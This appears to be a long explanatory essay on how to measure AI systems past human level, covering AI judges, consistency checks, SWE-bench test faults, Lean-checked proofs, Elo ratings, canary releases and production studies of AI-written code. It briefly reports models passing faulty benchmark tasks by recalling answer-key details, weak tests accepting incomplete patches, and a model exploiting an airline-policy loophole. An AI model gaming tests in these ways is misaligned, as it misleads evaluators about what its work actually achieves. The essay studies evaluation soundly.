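Many newer evaluations use an AI judge instead of experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. If a judge picks the better work 72% of the time, a system that does better work than the professional on every task will win only 72% of the comparisons.

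*WorkFactory* (2026) reports ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares the work of different systems. WorkPilot-27B has an Elo rating of 1612 and Nex-N2.5-mini has 1127, so WorkPilot-27B should win about 94% of the time. Such ratings can keep rising after systems pass human level, but they don't show where human level is unless the comparisons include human work.

Human graders have limits too. *GDPval* found that Claude's work stood out for its formatting and appearance, which are easier to judge than whether the figures are right. The blinding was also imperfect, because models had recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised AI work could mark it down out of dislike, or mark it up because they were easily impressed. Graders may also mistake a sound method for an error if they have never seen it before.

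### Finding contradictions

People can sometimes prove that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They choose related questions whose true answers must satisfy some rule, then check whether the system's answers satisfy it.

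They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. One test used positions with no pawns and no castling, where rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. These changes shifted Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. Once Black had made that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move allowed checkmate.

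Stronger play reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Searching deliberately for bad cases found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. The failure rate therefore depends partly on how the evaluator searches for failures, so it is a poor score for ranking systems unless all evaluators search in the same way.

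Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in language models. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse in later years, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect with more crimes on their record. These models are old, but the checks would work on newer ones.

Contradictions put an upper bound on accuracy. If a system's answers are divided into separate pairs and 10% of the pairs contain a contradiction, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. Passing the checks doesn't put a lower bound on accuracy. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself in these tests, but it would be useless. A system that fails some checks may also still be above human level. Leela failed some and would still beat any grandmaster.

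### Which methods give a lower bound?

To certify that a system is better than people, an evaluator needs a lower bound on its ability, which consistency checks can't provide. Planted bugs can, at least for the kinds of bugs that people know how to plant. If experts find 40 of 100 planted bugs and a system proves it has found 90 in the same time, the system is better at finding those bugs, whoever planted them. Xu and colleagues' method also gives a lower bound, but only if the system doesn't repeat the majority's mistakes too often, and the evaluator can't tell from agreement rates whether it does.

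Adjudication and side-by-side grading need people who can recognise a better answer when they see one, which is often realistic. Complementary labels require less, since each specialist only has to know what lies outside their own field. But all three methods fail when every expert makes the same mistake. If a system correctly diagnoses heart disease in a patient whose symptoms convince every cardiologist that the heart is fine, the adjudicator will side with the doctors, the specialist will rule out the right answer, and the grader will prefer the human's report.

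## Can tests, proofs and contests measure beyond human level?

If every expert makes the same mistake about a case, asking more experts won't help, and an evaluator needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone recognising the right answer. Environment-based verification seems to provide one, since the verdict depends on what happens when somebody runs or uses the output. People use the term for tests that programmers write, programs that check proofs, measured quantities such as running time, and games against an opponent. But each leaves some decisions to people, and some have a maximum score that good systems soon reach.

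### Tests written by people

SWE-bench collects real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the pull requests that fixed them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. An AI system gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and tries to fix the bug. Two groups of tests then run on the changed code. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group already passed and should still pass, which shows that the changes haven't broken anything those tests cover. The system never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

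A patch that no developer would have thought of can still pass, because nobody compares it with the developer's own fix. But a developer wrote the tests, usually to check one particular fix. In one problem, the developer's fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests load it by name. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct patch that calls the function something else fails, much like the c-CRAB suggestion that didn't use a TextField. In another problem, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

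A test like this penalises a correct solution just as a wrong label does. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve as described, even though three engineers had screened each of the benchmark's 500 problems for such faults in 2024. Faults are probably rarer in the rest, because models are more likely to fail on faulty problems. Guo found so many wrong labels among the images that classifiers got wrong for the same reason.

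About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A system that passed none of them would score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Systems can sometimes pass faulty problems by guessing the missing detail or remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. Passing this way is similar to scoring above 1 − e by repeating wrong labels, because the extra points come from knowledge of the answer key.

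OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while software engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

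If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so it must pass at least 75 broken ones. Some of these passes may be deserved, since a model can satisfy an overly strict test by guessing what the developer would have done. Others are probably undeserved, because an incomplete fix can pass when the tests cover too little, which was the fault engineers chose most often on 9.4% of all tasks.

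In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write extra tests for the parts of the program that the correct fix affects. The model then wrote patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, and added new tests to reject them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 30 leading agents' 11,041 passing patches, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. A sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks showed a similar drop, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

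Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required details specific to the developer's own fix, and they corrected those tests. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One problem involves changing how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, but the original tests used only passwords that were already text. The stricter test uses a number, and 25 patches fail it. Those patches may have a real bug, or the test may cover a case that wasn't part of the request.

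The stricter tests show that the old scores were too high. They also moved the top agent to fifth place, but much of the reshuffling is probably noise. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, and that deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many.

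### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is written in a computer language such as Lean, and every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks the steps. Checking them doesn't require understanding why the proof works, just as a person can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without knowing how to factor 8,051. A proof checker can therefore accept a proof that no mathematician could have found.

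This lets researchers score systems on problems whose answers nobody knows. For each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, a system must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving two of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, in which Astra solved three more. They spent over $220,000 across all attempts.

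One of the three extra problems dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. The kernel can confirm the disproof even if nobody understands the idea behind the construction.

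People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, one of the 68 conjectures says that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. If somebody typed "n ≥ 2" by mistake, a system could disprove the statement immediately. For n = 2, the sum would have to be 2, but three different fractions of this form add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Lean would accept the disproof, but the intended conjecture would remain unresolved.

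Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of the 68 formal statements for a public library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each of them against the original problem. Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. An earlier AI system worked on a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. It disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

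A proof checker also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom's 68 problems were all open in August 2026, and most had attracted a lot of attention from mathematicians, so solving one is good evidence of ability beyond what people had achieved. A person might still have been able to solve it with more time.

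The score can also understate a system's ability. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it can write the proof in Lean, particularly if Lean's mathematical library lacks standard results that the argument uses. The maximum score is 68, but human ability doesn't determine that limit, and mathematicians can add more open problems. For now, the benchmark is too hard to rank four of the five models, which all scored zero.

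### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. Its next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but others didn't. A company representative said that about half of the results had not been fully verified (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

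OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes this to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject an invalid proof step, but not a wrong citation or a missing hypothesis that left the theorem true but less interesting.

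When a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians mainly need to check the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and then decide whether the result matters. Without a Lean proof, they have to check the whole argument, and the verdict again depends on whether experts notice its mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three assigned to each. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would need roughly 1,400 to 2,200 reviews if none had a Lean proof.

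The Erdős set provides some later confirmation. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom had listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved on their benchmark page. They credit OpenAI's release with many of the solutions and link to the Lean proofs. This is much stronger evidence than the manuscripts alone, because the conjectures were on a public list before the release.

The most famous claims need more caution. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in computer science, among the claims that mathematicians had yet to confirm. A group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hadn't endorsed the findings either. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results OpenAI considered significant enough, so the number of manuscripts can't serve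 as a benchmark score.

### Measuring a quantity

Some tasks have a natural scale that continues past the best human result. Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that do best on a measured quantity. One such quantity was the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers. The best previous method that also extends to larger tables, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. Anyone can count the multiplications and check the algebra, so no expert has to judge whether the new method is better.

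Speed works in a similar way. In KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, models write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips (unrelated to the kernel in Lean). The benchmark checks that each kernel gives the right output and then measures its speed. The score is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as a reference program. If most systems pass at p = 1, an evaluator can raise p to 2 or 5 without writing new tasks.

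A measured quantity shows how far a system is above the human record, but usually not how much room is left. For instance, nobody knows whether 48 multiplications is the minimum. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) avoids this problem by building tasks for which a computer can prove that an answer is the best possible. Its benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in which an AI agent manages purchasing and manufacturing in ordinary business software. For example, the agent may have to fill several customers' orders on time at the lowest cost, given the warehouse stock and suppliers' prices.

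Rana and Ivanov specify each kind of task as a set of rules and an objective. A program called a constraint solver then finds a plan and proves that no plan within the rules does better. The same specification generates the instructions, the data in the business software, and the check on the agent's work. The check accepts any plan that follows the rules and is as good as the solver's. If an agent seems to beat the proven optimum, either the specification or the check contains an error.

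Suppose the cheapest possible plan costs $10,000, a purchasing manager's plan costs $10,500, and an agent's plan costs $10,100. The agent's plan is better than the manager's and could be at most 1% cheaper. The top of this scale is the best possible plan, not the best human one. Current models were far below that limit in Rana and Ivanov's tests, where they followed all the rules in 25.9% of trials and found an optimal plan in 17.4%.

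Such a benchmark can't show that a system is better than the solver. Rana and Ivanov discarded 457 candidate tasks because the solver ran out of time, and a very strong system might have done better than existing software on some of them. The solver also optimises only what people specify, in this case the rules and objectives that ten practitioners supplied over about 40 hours of interviews and reviews. If they forgot that a supplier often delivers late, the proven optimum could be a bad plan. Similarly, a benchmark that measures only speed may favour a program that no one can maintain.

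### When pass or fail stops ranking agents

Many benchmarks measure a quantity but leave most of that information out of the score. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents solve by typing commands, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only a pass or a fail, based on a threshold. Dong and colleagues argue that much apparent saturation comes from this kind of scoring.

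Leading agents can be so close together that pass rates can't separate them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, which leaves only 164 that can distinguish them. Among the top thirty, no two submissions adjacent in the ranking differed significantly, and the typical gap was one problem. On the larger original test set of 2,294 problems, scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly.

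More problems and better tests can help with this, but they don't help with the second problem, which is that a pass counts the same however far a system exceeds the bar. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which contestants compete for the best score on an optimisation problem. The average contest score divides the ten best models into three groups that differ significantly. When they instead gave a pass for beating the median human contestant, all ten models fell into a single group. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, so the passes showed almost nothing about how far above the median those models were.

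Raising the bar to the contest winner's score separated the ten best of the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. Distinguishing systems across a wide range of ability requires both a high bar for the strong ones and a low bar for the weak ones.

Dong and colleagues propose giving graded credit above the reference. If J is the measured quantity (with higher values better), the score on a task is:

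score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

The score is zero if the output fails a separate validity check. Otherwise it is limited to between 0 and 3. Suppose the baseline is the original program and an expert made it 4 times as fast. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2.

The score uses a logarithm so that if one change makes a program twice as fast and another makes it three times as fast, the credit for both together equals the sum of the credits for each. Logarithms are the only continuous functions that satisfy this requirement. They also keep a few extreme results from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total under a linear score and 11% under a logarithmic one.

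On ALE-Bench, this score restored the three groups. Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the quantities that the tests normally discard. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, three models passed every time, but one typically made the calculation 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast. Three attempts per task are weak evidence for ranking the models overall, but a roughly eightfold difference on one task is hard to dismiss.

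The limit of 3 gives the scale a maximum again. Dong and colleagues include it so that a single task with a weak reference can't dominate, and they recommend replacing the reference if systems hit the limit often. Only 4% of ALE-Bench runs did. A more serious limitation is that many tasks have no natural quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks in their sample did. A bug fix usually either works or doesn't, and a faster or shorter fix isn't necessarily better.

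The graded score also didn't help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass/fail scoring divided the top ten models into four groups, while graded scoring divided them into only three. The graded score seems most useful when many systems already exceed the reference.

Dong and colleagues would report cost separately from quality. Six Terminal-Bench agents with statistically tied pass rates differed by a factor of 7.3 in how much text they processed per run. Lower cost is useful, but combining it with quality in one number would require deciding how much quality a dollar is worth, and they would let people decide that for themselves.

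### Ratings beyond the best human

Chess ratings use the Elo formula. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Two players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A player with a 400-point lead should score 91%, and one with an 800-point lead 99%.

Ratings have no fixed maximum, but games against people are a poor way to compare programs that are much stronger than any person. Suppose one chess program is rated 800 points above a grandmaster and another 900 points above. They should score 99.0% and 99.4% against the grandmaster. Ignoring draws, each would have to play about 3,200 games before the difference between their scores exceeded the usual margin of error. If the programs play each other instead, the stronger one should score 64%, and about 45 games are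 enough.

Strength far beyond human level has to be measured through a chain of comparisons. The first program plays people, a stronger program plays the first, and so on, with each pair close enough for the weaker side to win or draw some games. Adding up the rating differences gives the gap between the last program and the best human. A program can therefore have a rating of 3558 when the highest human rating is below 2900, even though hardly anyone plays enough serious games against it to measure the gap directly.

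The calculation assumes that results against some opponents predict results against others. If A should score 91% against B, and B should score 91% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 99% against C. That can fail if A has a weakness that only C exploits. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its Go games against KataGo, a program far stronger than the best humans. Human amateurs could beat the new program. It won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo that a single rating can't represent.

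Chess ratings may also have a practical upper limit. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, programs that get close to it will draw nearly all their games and their ratings will converge. Organisers of computer tournaments already start many games from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results. People also choose the time limits and hardware, which can change the ranking, but once a game starts, nobody's opinion of the moves affects the result.

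### When voters decide the winner

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings with a formula like the one used for chess. A new model can always get a higher rating than the previous leader, so the scale looks as open-ended as the chess scale.

But each Chatbot Arena result is a person's judgement. Suppose two models answer a question about a rare drug interaction, and only one answer is correct. A visitor who doesn't know the pharmacology may vote for the wrong answer because it is clearer or sounds more confident. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators found that the length and formatting of answers affected votes, and they began to offer rankings that adjust for both. The adjustment removes some biases, but voters who don't know the subject can still choose a wrong answer.

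Random voting errors also shrink the rating gaps between models. If voters pick the better answer only 75% of the time, the Elo formula would put a perfect model 191 points above a poor one, however large the real difference. A stronger chess opponent makes it possible to measure a stronger program, but adding a stronger model to an arena doesn't help if voters can't tell which answer is better.

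The limit is still higher than what the voters could write themselves, and it rises further when they can test the answers. For example, a visitor who asks for a program and runs both versions may find that one crashes, so the vote depends partly on how the programs ran.

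## What can canary releases and production data show?

In a canary release, a software company can run two versions of its product on thousands of users at the same time and count what goes wrong with each, whereas a visitor who runs two programs before voting sees each work once, on one computer. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground as an early warning of gas.

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook on running reliable services, describes the procedure. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version, the canary, while the rest stays on the old version, the control. They compare metrics for the two versions, such as the share of requests that end in an error. If the canary does much worse, they return all traffic to the old version. Otherwise they give the new version a larger share and compare again, until it has replaced the old one.

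In Google's example, a new version has a defect that makes 20% of its requests fail. If it gets 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That can look like noise in the overall error rate, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. They also need to run both versions at the same time. If a company switched everyone over on Monday morning and compared the results with the weekend's, any difference might be due to customers using the service differently on business days.

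Canary releases have no answer key to protect and are different from canary strings, which help keep a benchmark's questions and answers out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that the builders of BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models, introduced a unique string of letters and digits to mark their test material. AI developers can then filter out any text that contains the string before they train a model.

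### A comparison that needs no judge

Suppose an AI system rewrites an online shop's payment code so that none of the shop's programmers can follow it. A cautious reviewer might reject it. In a canary release, some payments go through the old code and some through the new. If significantly fewer fail with the new code, it is better in that respect, even if nobody can say why and an expert is sure it is worse.

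People still decide which metrics a canary compares. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen that reflect problems users would notice. For its example service, it prefers error codes and response times to processor use, which can rise without affecting users. Error codes would not reveal the earlier payment bug, because a charge to the wrong customer still counts as a successful payment. Counting refund requests might reveal it, but only if customers complained before the comparison ended.

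Google also describes a safer arrangement called teeing, in which engineers send copies of live requests to the new version and throw away its responses. Bad responses can't harm users, but engineers also can't see what effects the responses would have had. If the two versions give different answers, the evaluation again depends on a judge to decide which is right.

*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. If this is about right, canary releases are very useful to Waze, but it has to prevent or catch most incidents in some other way.

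### How many requests does it take?

A canary can expose a disaster within minutes, but showing that a good system has become slightly better takes much longer. The usual formula for the number of requests needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the old and new versions. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a test at the 5% level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

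If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.05%, the first part of the formula is about 7.85 and the rest is about 6,000, so the test needs about 47,000 requests in each group. A shop with 10,000 payments a day could finish it in nine or ten days by splitting the payments evenly. If the shop sent only 5% of payments through the new code to protect its customers, the test would take roughly five weeks.

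When the new version halves the failure rate, the formula simplifies to about 47/p₁. The test needs about 470,000 requests in each group if the old version fails once in 10,000 requests, and about 47 million if it fails once in a million. In each case, the test ends with about 47 failures in the old group and 24 in the new one. At the same starting failure rate, smaller improvements take more requests to detect. Confirming a fall from 0.1% to 0.09% takes about 1.5 million requests in each group.

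By contrast, a version that fails on 20% of requests will stand out after a few dozen requests. Canary releases are therefore much better at stopping bad changes than at proving small improvements. A canary that shows no difference may have been too small to detect one.

These numbers are also correct only if requests are independent. If one customer's card fails 50 times in a row, that is closer to one independent failure than to 50, so a real test may need considerably more traffic than the formula gives.

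As systems improve, their remaining failures become rarer, so differences between them become harder to detect. This resembles benchmark saturation, except that the remedy is more users or more time. A large company may have plenty of both, but a hospital that wants to compare two versions of a diagnostic program may lack them.

### Changes that skip human review at Meta

Much of the production evidence on AI-written and AI-reviewed code doesn't come from randomised comparisons. The most striking safety figures come from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

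The rules depend on who or what wrote the change. When ordinary software makes a mechanical edit, such as reordering a list of imported files, people can approve the tool once and let all its changes through. An AI-written change must pass three checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that exclude certain changes, such as those to open-source code or code covered by financial-reporting law. The second is a machine-learned score that predicts how likely the change is to cause harm. The third is a review by a language model, which must classify every edit as a safe type, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that shows any sign of risk goes to a person.

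Meta also has AI agents that carry out recurring tasks from prepared instructions. Their changes can skip review only if the set of instructions used has had no production incidents in the previous 60 days. Changes written by people face a stricter risk limit, which by default admits only the safest 5%. Some of the admitted changes go live at once and get a human review afterwards, while others never get one.

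Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. But RADAR handles the safest changes and leaves the risky ones to human reviewers, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do.

In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about one-thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if the same people reviewed both groups. RADAR combines the score with several other filters, so this selection could explain much of the fiftyfold difference.

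Adams and colleagues also calculate the incident and revert rates out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of them. If the rest never went live, they couldn't have caused an incident or needed reverting. The revert rate among merged changes would then be about half that of other changes, not a third.

Domain experts' examination of the incidents is more informative about whether skipping human review did harm. They apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of the incidents, though the footnote reporting this is rather unclear. That would be reassuring, but it is an opinion about what a reviewer would have noticed.

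Meta later relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety didn't suffer, but they give revert and incident rates only for all changes combined, so a rise after Meta relaxed the limit might not be visible. They acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random, that the rules shifted during the rollout, and that developers sometimes fix a fault without recording an incident.

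Meta could settle the question by taking the changes that RADAR would approve and sending a random half of them to human reviewers. If one in 10,000 of these changes causes an incident, Meta would need about 470,000 changes in each group to detect a halving of that rate. At RADAR's peak rate of 25,000 reviews a day, with about 60% approved, Meta could collect enough in roughly two months. But people would have to review nearly half a million changes that RADAR is supposed to review for them.

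### Reverts after companies adopt AI

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Over that year, the AI-generated share of new code in major languages rose from 29% to 69%, counting only code whose origin was known. In C++, the revert rate for AI-generated changes was typically about 0.9 times the rate for human-written ones.

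Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated code did slightly better than human code on reverts, but its use of computing resources grew more. Processor use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level in functions written mostly by AI and to 1.25 times in functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times and 1.25 times, respectively. The AI-generated code contained about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to standard library functions, which are often better optimised.

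Increases like these don't crash a program, so they rarely give anyone a reason to revert a change. A canary would probably miss them too, because a team that releases every day can't let each canary run for a year, and Google's engineers considered processor use too noisy a metric for their example. AI may not have caused the extra growth, though. Tran and colleagues compared functions with similar amounts of editing, but developers may have used AI for different kinds of work.

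The revert rate doesn't measure the AI's coding ability alone either. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before merging, and they failed to build about 1.3 times as often. The revert rate includes only faults that reviewers and automated checks missed. With weaker reviewers, the same AI system might have had a higher revert rate than people.

At another company, human review became less common as AI use grew. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of all pull requests that got any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review had risen from about 19% to 84%.

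Reverts nevertheless made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But they also estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 with AI use, while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Customers are affected by the number of changes that go wrong, which rose even though the share fell.

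Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. If fewer people read the code, some faults may stay hidden for longer, which could lower the revert rate. He and colleagues list defects, incidents and maintainability among the things that their measures miss.

An average over all AI-written code may also be a poor guide to any particular agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five coding agents with human code in real projects, including how often developers revert it and how much they rewrite it after merging. On several measures, the agents differ more from one another than from people.

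### How often do teams have such signals?

Google and Meta record what happens to almost every change, which most teams that build AI agents can't do. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). The survey covered 86 agents in regular use or in a pilot. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests. A canary release is in effect a cautious A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results.

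Human judgement was still the most common evaluation method in the survey. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question, 74% had people check the agent's work and 52% used a language model as a judge, with some doing both. With so few answers, the true share using human checks could be between about 57% and 86%. Many respondents also probably came from the research team's professional networks.

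Most of these agents had no outcome as quick and clear as a server crash. Coding agents were an exception, since a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. One team's agent handled insurance approvals for medical treatment. The team learned about the agent's mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, so a one-day canary release would have revealed almost none of them.

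User reactions arrive much sooner. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that ratings and bug reports reveal problems nobody had anticipated, but few users submit any, and those who do tend to report severe problems. A/B tests avoid this selection bias by measuring what all users do, such as whether they finish a task or come back. These tests take days or weeks and give little indication of why one version did better.

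These reactions mostly measure satisfaction. A customer who gets a confident but wrong answer about a tax rule may rate it highly and discover the mistake a year later. Developers can likewise act on an AI reviewer's comment without realizing it is wrong.

The choice of outcome also determines whose interests count. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the customer. An A/B test would probably have favoured the model if it measured customer satisfaction, but might not have if it measured the airline's revenue.

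### Better than the old version, or better than people?

Suppose an AI system answers customers' billing questions, and a canary release shows that a new version has cut serious mistakes from 0.1% of cases to 0.05%. The company's human staff might still do better, making serious mistakes in only 0.02% of cases. To find out whether the system is better than people, the company needs a third group of cases that people handle. Only 39% of respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey compared their agent with an alternative such as people or ordinary software, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

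The company also has to assign the cases at random. Companies often pass difficult cases to people, as Meta does with risky code, and this makes the AI system look better than it is. If the cases are comparable and the system makes significantly fewer mistakes, it is better at this job than the staff who took part, even if none of them could explain how it works. This wouldn't show that the system is better than the best staff member, or that it would do as well with another company's customers.

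The system also has to work alone. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If staff correct the system's answers before customers see them, the comparison measures the system and the staff together. Even without staff, it measures the whole product, including the instructions, the customer database and the software that connects them to the model. A better database could halve the mistakes without any change in the model's ability.

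The human group can be expensive. If people make serious mistakes in 0.1% of cases and the system in 0.05%, the company needs about 47,000 cases in each group to detect the difference. At ten minutes per case, the human group would take about 7,800 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Even with an unlimited number of AI cases, people would still have to handle about 31,000. A company whose staff already answer thousands of billing questions a week could run the test at little extra cost, but one that has replaced its staff would have to hire people.

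Linking several comparisons, as chess ratings do, can give a misleading estimate if the work has changed between them. Suppose the first version matched the staff two years ago, and two later versions each halved the mistakes. The latest should then make a quarter as many mistakes as people. But customers may be asking harder questions now, or the company may have simplified its bills, which would help people as much as the system. The company can check by continuing to send a small random share of cases to people, though at 20 cases a day it would take more than four years to collect 31,000.

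## Can real-world outcomes serve as labels outside software?

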